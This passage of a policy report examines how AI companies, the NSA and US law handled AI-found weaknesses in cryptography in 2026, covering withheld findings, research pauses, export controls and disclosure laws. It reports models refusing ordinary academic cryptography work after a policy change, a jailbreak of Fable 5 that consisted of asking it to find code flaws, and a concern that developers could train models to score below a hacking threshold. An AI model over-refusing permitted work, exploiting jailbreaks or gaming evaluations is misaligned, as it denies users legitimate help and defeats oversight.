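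The group also asked AI laboratories to report what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break and how much effort they had spent on each. Researchers seldom get credit for failing to break something, but a bank choosing between two designs would want to know that a strong model had worked on one of them for months without breaking it. A rival could use the same report to avoid unproductive work, though it would learn mainly where not to attack.

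### What the two companies withheld

In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

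| | Lattice results | Withheld results |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the attack | Astronomical, and only on a large quantum computer | Not disclosed; the companies say there is no immediate threat |
| Systems affected | New standards that many organisations have yet to adopt | Cryptography in use now; neither the companies nor the government has named it |
| Time needed to replace them | Short where organisations have not yet installed them | Years for most large organisations |
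| Who can check the claim | Any cryptographer | The companies, the government and the few people they have briefed |

The public can only guess at the first row, but the companies' own plans are a clue. They had expected to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography over several years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier. They are taking on this expense knowing the details. They probably don't expect an attack within weeks, or they would be doing something more drastic, but they seem unwilling to rely on the old cryptography for several more years.

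Most organisations will take longer. The government was already in a hurry before the findings became public. In June, Vought (2026) told federal agencies how to carry out an executive order that sped up their migration, in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Reports of the deadline differ. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) gives 2030 for the whole transition, while Matishak and Martin give 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest. Google aims for 2029. Some old equipment can't be updated, so its owners will have to replace it.

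Replacing vulnerable encryption can't protect everything. Spies already record encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later, and an upgrade in 2028 won't protect a message recorded in 2025. Replacement works better against forged signatures, because an attacker gains little from forging a signature that computers no longer accept.

The two decisions therefore look consistent on the factors that decide whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. In the earlier comparison, where defenders could repair only 5% of systems in time, silence was better unless attackers had more than about a 96% chance of finding the weakness themselves. If defenders could repair half the systems in time, the same calculation would favour publishing once that chance passed about 58%. The case for secrecy weakens as the migration proceeds, but the joint statement gives no date for publishing the methods.

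Two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that other developers could find some too. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the companies may have found different weaknesses, and both have models that most competitors can't match.

### The warning and its costs

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the main US eavesdropping and code-breaking agency and also protects the government's most sensitive networks. On December 2 it told the owners of those networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. In a joint statement with two other agencies, it said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight large companies backed the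 call for a faster transition and that the agency did not say which systems were affected.

Rumours had started before any announcement. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) describes the last weekend of November, when the Guardian reported talk of major findings at AI laboratories and speculation filled social media. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, had to address a rumour that someone had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA, one of the two most widely used kinds of public-key cryptography. A security engineer at Anthropic had just announced the review group, which promised a statement on its website. The engineer had to explain that the group was independent and that the post was not a hint. The private review of the lattice papers was careful and lasted only two weeks, but it may have added to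 the rumours.

The December warning settled little. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the guesses that followed. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two widely used kinds, were both affected. Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he trusted that a common elliptic curve was broken. He warned, though, that cryptographers may call a system broken when an attack is faster than it should be, even if nobody could carry it out. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

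Filippo Valsorda concluded from the NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, while RSA might do as a stopgap (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The NSA suggested larger versions of RSA as a stopgap, but it did not say that any of the methods it told operators to remove had been weakened. The government does not currently approve any of those methods for its most sensitive systems, so the instruction to remove them is little evidence that they have been weakened.

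A defender who has to choose between these readings can waste a lot of time. Suppose a bank has 1,200 systems to upgrade and can do 100 a month, and only 300 of them use the weakened cryptography. If the bank knows which cryptography is weakened, it can protect all 300 within three months. If it doesn't know, and its upgrade order is unrelated to the weakness, about half of the 300 will still be exposed after six months. But a foreign code-breaker could use the same information to decide where to look. Valsorda was able to draw a conclusion from the NSA's guidance, but the guidance was too vague for a bank to be sure of that conclusion.

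Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, reports that the warning also set off a dramatic fall in the price of bitcoin, which relies on digital signatures to prove ownership. Soghoian is more worried that a rushed upgrade could take important systems down. He compares the upgrade to the work done before 2000 to fix computers that stored years as two digits, but without the years of planning and testing that work had. The head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre asked most users to take a "measured approach" to the migration.

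Still, the warning had some of its intended effect. Google and Mozilla sped up their plans. Within hours, the coins in four bitcoin wallets that had been inactive since the currency's first year were moved to more secure addresses. Experts consulted for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. An organisation can act on a vague warning if it only needs to know that it should hurry, but such a warning is little help in deciding what to upgrade first.

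Few people could vouch for the warning, which made the confusion worse. In its only statement, NIST named no algorithms and did not seem to address the private findings. As Soghoian understands it, the people who know the details have promised secrecy and would lose access to further information if they spoke. Independent experts could have reduced the confusion without revealing a method. The review group had explained within two weeks why the lattice attack was impractical, and a similar group with access to the withheld findings could publish its view of how urgent they are. The companies could also publish a hash of their papers, as Anthropic does for software flaws, so that readers could later confirm what the companies knew when they published it.

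### Who asked for a pause

Several news organisations reported in early December that the leading American companies had stopped much of their cryptanalysis at the NSA's request, which is different from withholding results. Much of the reporting relies on unnamed sources.

The Reuters report is the fullest account and relies on two such people. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relays an Axios report that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026), by a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, gives a chronology that includes reports by other newspapers.

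| 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | The companies begin private talks with the government about their unexpectedly fast progress | Press report on private talks |
| October | Anthropic puts its cryptography research on hold | One unnamed person |
| November | Google's cryptography research comes to a standstill | Two unnamed people |
| November 30 | The Information reports that OpenAI recently paused work on potential cryptography breakthroughs | Press report |
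| December 2 | The NSA publishes its warning | Public statement |
| December 4 | The Financial Times reports that the NSA asked companies to pause and leave further work to small teams cooperating with it | Press report; the NSA has not confirmed it |
| December 5 | OpenAI and Anthropic confirm the weaknesses and announce limits on their models | Public statement |
| December 6 | Reuters reports that the NSA is weighing new rules | Two unnamed people |
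| December 8 | The NSA denies that it is slowing technology down | Public statement |

Reuters' sources said all three companies had paused at the NSA's request, while Axios reported that it was unclear whether all of them had. Anthropic published the lattice papers during its reported pause, so the pause can't have covered the release of all finished work.

The NSA's reply leaves open whether it asked for a pause. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, notes that the agency did not say whether it had. Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, quotes its statement that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". The agency said it aims to protect the companies from foreign intelligence services that target their models, research and people, so that American technology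 can develop "at full speed with confidence". The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) treats the statement as an apparent response to the reports of a pause and of new restrictions. But an agency could ask three companies to stop one line of research and still believe that it was not slowing technology in general.

### The rules under discussion

According to Reuters' sources, the NSA has shared proposed rules with the companies. Under these rules, people in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptographic work. The agency would be the first to see any significant code-breaking finding. Companies would also have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

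The three proposals address different dangers. Clearances would make it harder for a foreign spy to get a job with access to the results. Limits on customers would address misuse by anyone with an account. A first look would give the agency time to protect government systems, but it would also give the agency's code-breakers time to use the weakness against other countries.

Clearances would disrupt research the most, because AI companies employ experts from all over the world. The companies would have to seek exemptions or move the work to American staff. One of Reuters' sources said the government might even classify some foreign cryptographers' work and forbid them to read it.

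Grubbs reports that Anthropic changed its usage policy while he was writing his essay. Customers may no longer use Claude to develop new or improved ways to break widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems that cryptography's security depends on. The ban applies even to customers whom Anthropic has vetted for security work. The company accepts that its safeguards may also block harmless work, including the design of new cryptography and some number theory.

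Anthropic expects the safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models, or six in every 100,000. But cryptographers are a tiny share of users, so the share of their sessions affected could be much higher. If they account for one session in 10,000, the safeguards could affect up to 60% of their sessions and stay within Anthropic's figure. Grubbs had already heard from colleagues that models were refusing ordinary academic work they would have helped with a few weeks earlier.

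### Would a pause keep the results from China?

According to Axios, intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' findings and use them to break encryption. Findings are easier to steal than a large model, whose weights fill many disks, because a mathematical argument may be short enough to email or memorize. Not doing the research at all would avoid this risk.

Opponents of the pause think China will find the weaknesses anyway. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign AI companies would freely do the research that Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The investor Nic Carter expects open-weight Chinese models to make the same discoveries after six to nine months, and he doubts whoever finds the weaknesses would warn anybody.

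The blogger thezvi, in Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, puts the lag closer to 12 months. If the pause began in early October 2026, these estimates give the following dates for a rival to reach the same level:

| Estimated lag | Rival reaches the October 2026 level |
|---|---|
| 90 days | Early January 2027 |
| 6 to 9 months | April to July 2027 |
| 12 months | October 2027 |

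The dates are based on the assumption that Chinese laboratories will look for weaknesses as soon as their models are good enough. The NSA's warning has made that more likely, because the laboratories now know there is something to find. OpenAI and Anthropic would finish their own migration in time if the lag were 12 months, but not if it were 90 days. The federal deadlines are years too late under all these estimates, so a pause can protect only the organisations that move unusually fast.

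Mowshowitz thinks a pause in code-breaking research gains between a few months and a year or two. But the companies are still training better models, which make code-breaking easier whether or not anyone at the company tries it. A spy who steals the weights can then do the research that the company has postponed. If the companies later resumed the work, they might find many weaknesses too quickly for defenders to keep up. In the meantime, nobody knows which systems will fail next, and it is harder to persuade people to replace cryptography that no one has shown to be weak.

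He would accept the pause anyway if the consequences of a break were bad enough. He also disagrees with Soghoian that governments can't restrict mathematics, because they have done so for decades. He thinks China would probably use a break quietly for spying, and perhaps to steal the AI companies' weights, rather than to cause visible chaos. This makes the loss of early warning more serious, since defenders could not count on noticing the attacks.

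Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, distinguishes between disclosing discoveries cautiously and slowing discovery down. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), she supports cautious disclosure because defenders need time to assess a dangerous finding and respond. She also welcomes closer work between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers. But people trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried to break it and failed. If the strongest attackers available stop trying, that trust rests on older and weaker tests. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a business interest in the field's health, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

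OpenAI and Anthropic cited her in their joint statement and added that American laboratories are not the only ones. Because the two companies had reportedly stopped this research at the government's request, the passage suggests that they did not entirely agree with the request.

Her argument is most persuasive for the new standards. The government is telling everybody to move to ML-KEM and ML-DSA as fast as possible. If those have a weakness too, it would be much better to find it before banks and hospitals finish installing them. A general pause on cryptanalysis removes some of the best tools for finding such a weakness, as does a ban like Anthropic's, which stops customers from attacking post-quantum systems as well as older ones. The government could instead let companies keep testing the new standards and stop them only from attacking the old ones, which are already due for replacement.

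Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a reason why this division might fail. Designing a new algorithm means searching for attacks on it, and those attacks can often also be applied to older algorithms. A laboratory testing ML-KEM might accidentally find a way to break a system that half the internet still uses. That risk is a better reason to test under strict security and report the findings carefully than to stop testing.

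### Who should decide

Altman concludes that the government should decide in what order companies test algorithms, warn defenders and publish results, and "who sees what when". He thinks the government was right to claim this decision because encryption matters so much to national security.

His argument can be made stronger. An AI company doesn't know which military systems depend on a weak algorithm or what foreign code-breakers already have, and it can't order a power company to upgrade. If three competing companies each decided separately, the least cautious one would determine what became public. Mowshowitz also thinks the government is by far the best equipped to decide, and Axios reported that no other federal agency has the technical staff to handle an encryption crisis.

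However, the NSA has the same conflict of interest here as with software flaws, since it loses the use of any weakness it reports to defenders. Soghoian points out that outsiders can't tell whether the agency already knew of these weaknesses. If it did, disclosing them could have let the world begin replacing the affected cryptography years earlier and with less disruption. The government's process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. Soghoian wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in such decisions.

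*The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that limits on research would leave consumers, companies and the government itself more exposed, because outsiders find weaknesses that officials miss or would rather keep. It cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device the government proposed in 1993 that would have let officials recover users' keys. The government eventually dropped the plan after the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious vulnerability in the design. The paper also cites documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013, which showed that the NSA had secretly worked to weaken cryptography, including by influencing a standard that NIST later withdrew.

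These cases are a reason to send any finding that goes to the NSA first to a second recipient too, such as an independent group of cryptographers, so that someone without an interest in exploiting the weakness also knows how long defenders have been waiting. They don't prove that the NSA is acting in bad faith now. Its December warning pushed people towards stronger cryptography, which makes its own spying harder.

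### The earlier dispute with academics

The NSA has tried to slow the publication of cryptographic research before. In the 1970s academics began making important discoveries in a field that had belonged almost entirely to governments. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, warned the professional society IEEE that papers at an upcoming conference might violate arms export rules. The agency said he had acted on his own. After taking legal advice, Martin Hellman of Stanford, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, presented his students' papers himself to protect the students from prosecution.

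In 1978 the US government imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device that George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, had tried to patent. It withdrew the order within months after protests. Bobby Inman, the director of the National Security Agency, then argued publicly that unrestricted publication could harm national security, and sought an agreement with universities.

In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education proposed that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but researchers could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he opposed any such restraint. Many researchers cooperated, the agency asked for few changes, and academic cryptography continued to grow. The limits of the arrangement became obvious in 1989, when the NSA objected to a paper by Ralph Merkle, then at Xerox, and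 somebody put a copy on the internet.

The NSA's review scheme in the 1980s relied on voluntary cooperation, as Gregory Breit's committee on fission papers had in 1940, but it was milder because it left the final decision to the authors. The reported pauses of 2026 also seem to be voluntary, but they are more restrictive than either. They stop research before it produces a discovery, while the NSA's reviewers could only delay papers on work that was already finished.

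The other change is who controls the tools. Hellman and his students needed mathematics, paper and a university computer, and no company could take those away. A cryptographer who relies on a leading AI model can lose access if the company changes its policy. Grubbs fears that the NSA could in this way end independent academic research in cryptography, as it has sought to do at various times over the past half-century. He expects Google and Oracle to negotiate exceptions, while start-ups and universities go without. Young cryptographers would then study outside the United States or join AI companies, where they would work in secret.

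Whether his fear is justified depends on how much better than people the models become. If a good cryptographer can still make progress without them, the restrictions are only an irritation. But the companies' models have already found weaknesses that generations of experts had missed, and researchers without them may soon be unable to check whether a new system is safe. Grubbs also warns that the restrictions create a more immediate problem, because engineers replacing the weak cryptography need the same models to identify vulnerable systems and test new designs.

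AI companies could follow a less drastic rule, modelled on the 1981 arrangement. They would continue their cryptanalysis under tight security and submit the findings for review before publication, and the reviewers would have to explain any request for delay. Copying the arrangement exactly would be unwise because it let authors ignore the reviewers, and an author who did so could publish a working attack on cryptography that banks still use. A fixed period of secrecy, renewable only with the consent of reviewers outside the NSA, would deal with that danger and still let the research continue. The period would need to last years, compared with the 30 to 90 days that newer disclosure policies give software makers, and the reviewers would have to judge whether organisations using the cryptography were replacing it or merely waiting.

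## How governments restrict or require disclosure

In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said the Trump administration's handling of new AI models had become a "de facto" licensing system, in which a company needs permission before it releases a product. Congress has not created such a system for AI, but in June 2026 officials made Anthropic withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third. How well the label fits depends on whether the companies could lawfully have refused. The US government has four main tools for stopping a disclosure: classification, court orders, export controls and informal requests. Only some of these are legally binding.

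### Classification

Classifying information makes it unlawful for the people entrusted with it to share it with anyone who lacks a clearance. But under the executive order that has governed classification since 2009, officials can classify only information that the US government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. They normally cannot classify a weakness in encryption that a company finds using its own money and computers.

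In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear weapon design data secret from the moment they exist, even if a private citizen worked them out. The Invention Secrecy Act lets the government keep a patent application secret, as it briefly did with George Davida's application for a cipher device in 1978. Neither law covers AI models in general, and a developer can avoid the Invention Secrecy Act by not applying for a patent.

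President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) in September 1985, when officials feared that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American science. The directive made classification the way to control federally funded fundamental research at universities. Officials may not restrict publication of this research without classifying it, unless a statute allows them to. This was meant to rule out a grey area of research that is officially open but that scientists can't freely discuss.

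The directive does little for the leading AI companies. It covers federally funded research, and its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary work. A university team with a federal grant can invoke it to publish a new training method, but Google can't. It is also only presidential policy, so a later president could revoke it. The NSA's reported proposals on cryptanalysis would create the kind of grey area the directive was meant to prevent, though mostly in companies it never protected.

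### The hydrogen bomb article

A court can order someone not to publish, but American judges rarely do. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because courts strongly presume that any restraint before publication is unconstitutional.

In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin, Robert Warren, barred *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and factory tours. The government argued that the Atomic Energy Act made the information secret regardless of how he got it.

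Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a bomb takes a large industrial effort, but he thought it might help a medium-sized nation build one faster. Such a nation falls in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone because it can use the information but does not already have it. Warren also weighed the harm of wrongly infringing the magazine's rights against the risk that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to a nuclear war.

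The order blocking *The Progressive*'s article lasted about six months. In September, with an appeal pending, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article. No appeals court decided whether the government may suppress information that a private person has worked out without access to secrets.

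A court order against an AI laboratory would have the same practical problem, because it would bind only the people named in it and not the next laboratory to make the discovery. Suing would also reveal that the information is valuable. The government's legal position would probably be weaker than in 1979, since AI has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act. The government might still persuade a judge to block publication of a working attack on the encryption that banks use. Blocking a paper on a general training method would be much harder, because the harm is several steps away.

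### Source code as speech

Until the 1990s the State Department treated strong encryption software as a weapon that nobody could export without a licence. In 1994 the department let an engineer, Philip Karn, export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which had source code printed in it, but refused to let him export a disk containing the same code.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 over the right to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. The trial judge held that source code is speech. In May 1999 two of three appeals judges agreed that the licensing rules were unconstitutional as applied to it, because officials had too much discretion and applicants could not adequately challenge a refusal in court. The full appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before it could do so,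 and *Bernstein* left no binding precedent on appeal. In 2000 a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the Constitution protects source code, but added that judges should consider what the code can do when deciding how far the government may regulate it.

Model weights are harder to classify as speech than source code, which programmers write partly for each other to read. Nobody writes the billions of numbers in a model, and hardly anybody can read them. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) thinks recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open weights.

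Constitutional protection therefore seems to weaken as a disclosure becomes easier to use. A paper on a training method is plainly speech, the code probably is, and the weights may not be. This pattern fits concerns about misuse fairly well, but not concerns about a rival state, which may need only the paper.

### Published papers and withheld weights

The Commerce Department's export rules cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, but exclude most of what researchers publish. Unclassified technology and most software are excluded once anyone can obtain and share them without restriction, for example through a library, an open conference or a public website. The exclusion also covers papers submitted to a journal. A separate exclusion covers fundamental research that its authors intend to publish, provided they have not accepted limits on publication for commercial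 or security reasons. Some encryption software remains controlled even after publication.

The US export-control exemption for published material doesn't cover withheld weights. A cautious developer that keeps a dangerous model on its own servers may therefore need a licence to send the weights abroad, but might need none if it recklessly posted them online. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled the closed weights of the most powerful models and exempted open ones. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was scrapping the rule.

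There is a practical reason for the difference. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so the government has to intervene at some other point, if it can. But the exclusion also makes export rules a poor way to stop the publication of results like those OpenAI and Anthropic withheld in December. A mathematical paper becomes exempt when its authors decide to publish it, which helps explain why the government would rely on requests.

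### The letter of June 12

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls on AI models in a new way. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its two most advanced models, without a licence. The ban applied both inside and outside the United States, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg News.

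Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said the letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, that essentially consisted of asking the model to read code and fix the flaws. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known flaws, and said other public models could find them too. It also argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to every jailbreak, so applying the same standard generally would halt almost all new releases.

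The public can't check the government's account because officials have not released their evidence. Even if Anthropic was right about the demonstration, the government may have worried that a narrow jailbreak would soon lead to a broader one.

The law firm Mayer Brown examined the legal basis for these controls in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce Secretary Lutnick cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills give some factual support for that worry, but it knows of no precedent for using the second power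 to require a licence for every foreigner.

A larger difficulty is whether letting someone use a model counts as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department took the view that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have that power.

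Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether giving foreigners access to an AI model counts as an export. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But a customer who prompts a model sees only its answer, not the weights, design or code. The government could reply that a rival can copy much of a model by distilling its answers. The essay compares this with compiled software, from which a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code. The rules don't treat giving compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as an export, so the possibility of reconstruction has not previously been enough to make a release an export.

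The reply about distillation is stronger for AI than for ordinary software, since Chinese laboratories have reportedly distilled models on a large scale, but it still doesn't justify so wide a ban. The customer who sued on June 23 was a legal technology company with employees in Canada. A measure aimed at distillation would limit suspiciously heavy use, or use by particular companies.

The same essay suggests that Anthropic might have qualified for the exclusion for published software. That argument seems weaker than the first one and conflicts with it. If customers never receive the model, Anthropic has not published it to them either.

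On June 18, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asking whether the department had followed the statute's interagency and public-notice process, whether other models had the same capability, and whether anyone had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none.

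Access returned in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which mentioned a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models. The department lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic restored both models worldwide the next day, as it announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They had been unavailable to most customers for 19 days.

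With the controls gone, a court may see no reason to decide whether they were lawful. The government had likewise dropped the *Progressive* case and relaxed the encryption rules before a final ruling on appeal. Each time, it kept a power that the courts had not fully tested, which helps when it asks companies to cooperate voluntarily.

### Requests and the June order

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), ten days before the letter. It instructs agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to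 choose those partners. The 30 days come before the partners' access, not necessarily right before public release, so defenders could still get a head start on the public.

The order also favours wider access by directing agencies to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Project Glasswing initially left out these kinds of organisation.

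Participation is voluntary, and the section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August article from the Center for American Progress, also by Conner, calls the June 12 letter a stark contradiction of that clause. The letter did contradict its spirit, but legally the clause limits only what that section authorises. Another clause preserves agencies' existing statutory powers, and the Commerce Department claimed to be using one of them.

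On June 25, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and launched a limited preview the next day. According to RANE (2026), the company also said that such an arrangement should not become permanent practice. OpenAI made the model generally available on July 9.

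Officials deny that they gave permission. One told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) on the end of the restrictions that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release. That appears to be legally correct. But two weeks earlier, OpenAI had seen the government shut off a competitor's best models with at most a few hours' notice. A company in that position would probably agree to a short delay even if its lawyers expected to win in court.

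This view has come from both the progressive Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, which published *What Should Be Done* (2026). When Trump signed the order, the paper's author argued that it really set up involuntary preapproval, and by June 26 thought events had proved this right.

| US action in 2026 | Legal force | What the public doesn't know |
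|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2 | Binds agencies; voluntary for developers | The hacking test and the threshold, which are classified |
| Letter to Anthropic, June 12 | A command backed by penalties, on disputed authority | The evidence behind it |
| Request to OpenAI, June | None known | What would have followed a refusal |
| Framework for developers, August | Reportedly voluntary | The text |
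| NSA reviews of unreleased models | Unclear | Which models, how many and on what grounds |

"De facto licensing" fairly describes the pressure on the leading American companies in June. It is harder to say whether it describes a lasting system, because the administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but has not published it. According to Conner, it was still unclear in October which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether participating developers can still share models with foreign governments. Sharing with foreign governments matters for safety because the UK's AI Security Institute has provided some of the best independent tests. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group Protect Democracy sued for information about the framework in September.

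The NSA's role is the least clear. In August, its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down. It also reported that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but did not name them. The "several" could be just Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, so the report does not establish that the administration also rejected others secretly.

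VandeHei considers the arrangement smart. The government has good reason to classify its hacking test because a published test would show attackers which skills the government fears most and let developers train models to score below the threshold. But that doesn't justify hiding who decides, how long a review can last or how a company can appeal. Conner worries that a president could use hidden rules to favour one company over its competitor, or give one political party's committee early access before an election. He wants Congress to grant a power to restrict models temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a transparent process set by statute.

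The framework doesn't cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Voluntary cooperation with American developers was never likely to restrain Chinese laboratories such as the makers of Kimi K3 and Qwen. For now the government has more influence over companies that already restrict their models than over those that release the weights openly.

### Laws that require disclosure

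Governments also require developers to disclose information. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, closely resembles SB 53 after amendments. The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties, and developers can use a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 to show that they meet them.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
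|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developers of general-purpose models, with more duties above about 10^25 operations |
| What the public gets | A safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises its catastrophic risks | A summary of the training data; summaries of safety frameworks and model reports where these help to assess or reduce serious risks |
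| What only officials get | Summaries of the risks from models in internal use; reports of serious incidents | Technical documentation on request; full safety frameworks and model reports; reports of serious incidents |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What developers may remove from published versions | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information |

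The New York law gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, compared with California's usual 15 days. New York is also setting up an office in its financial regulator to oversee the developers.

These laws mostly require the kinds of information about risks and safeguards that the leading American companies already reveal, but they make disclosure mandatory and set deadlines for it. A developer covered by SB 53, for example, can no longer release a model and publish its safety report weeks later, as Google and OpenAI did in 2025. None of the laws requires a company to publish how it trained a model in enough detail for others to repeat the work.

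European officials can learn much more than the public can. They may request documentation of a model's design, its size, and the computing power and energy used to train it, most of which OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. This arrangement is sensible for information that would help a competitor but is also useful for judging risk, provided officials have the staff to understand it and the security to protect it. Developers of free open-source models don't have to prepare this documentation unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

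The exceptions are broad enough that a developer could hide an embarrassing test result by calling it a trade secret. California tries to limit this by requiring the developer to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as security allows, and to keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could compare it with the published one. SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities, so the authorities don't have to rely only on the company's own account.

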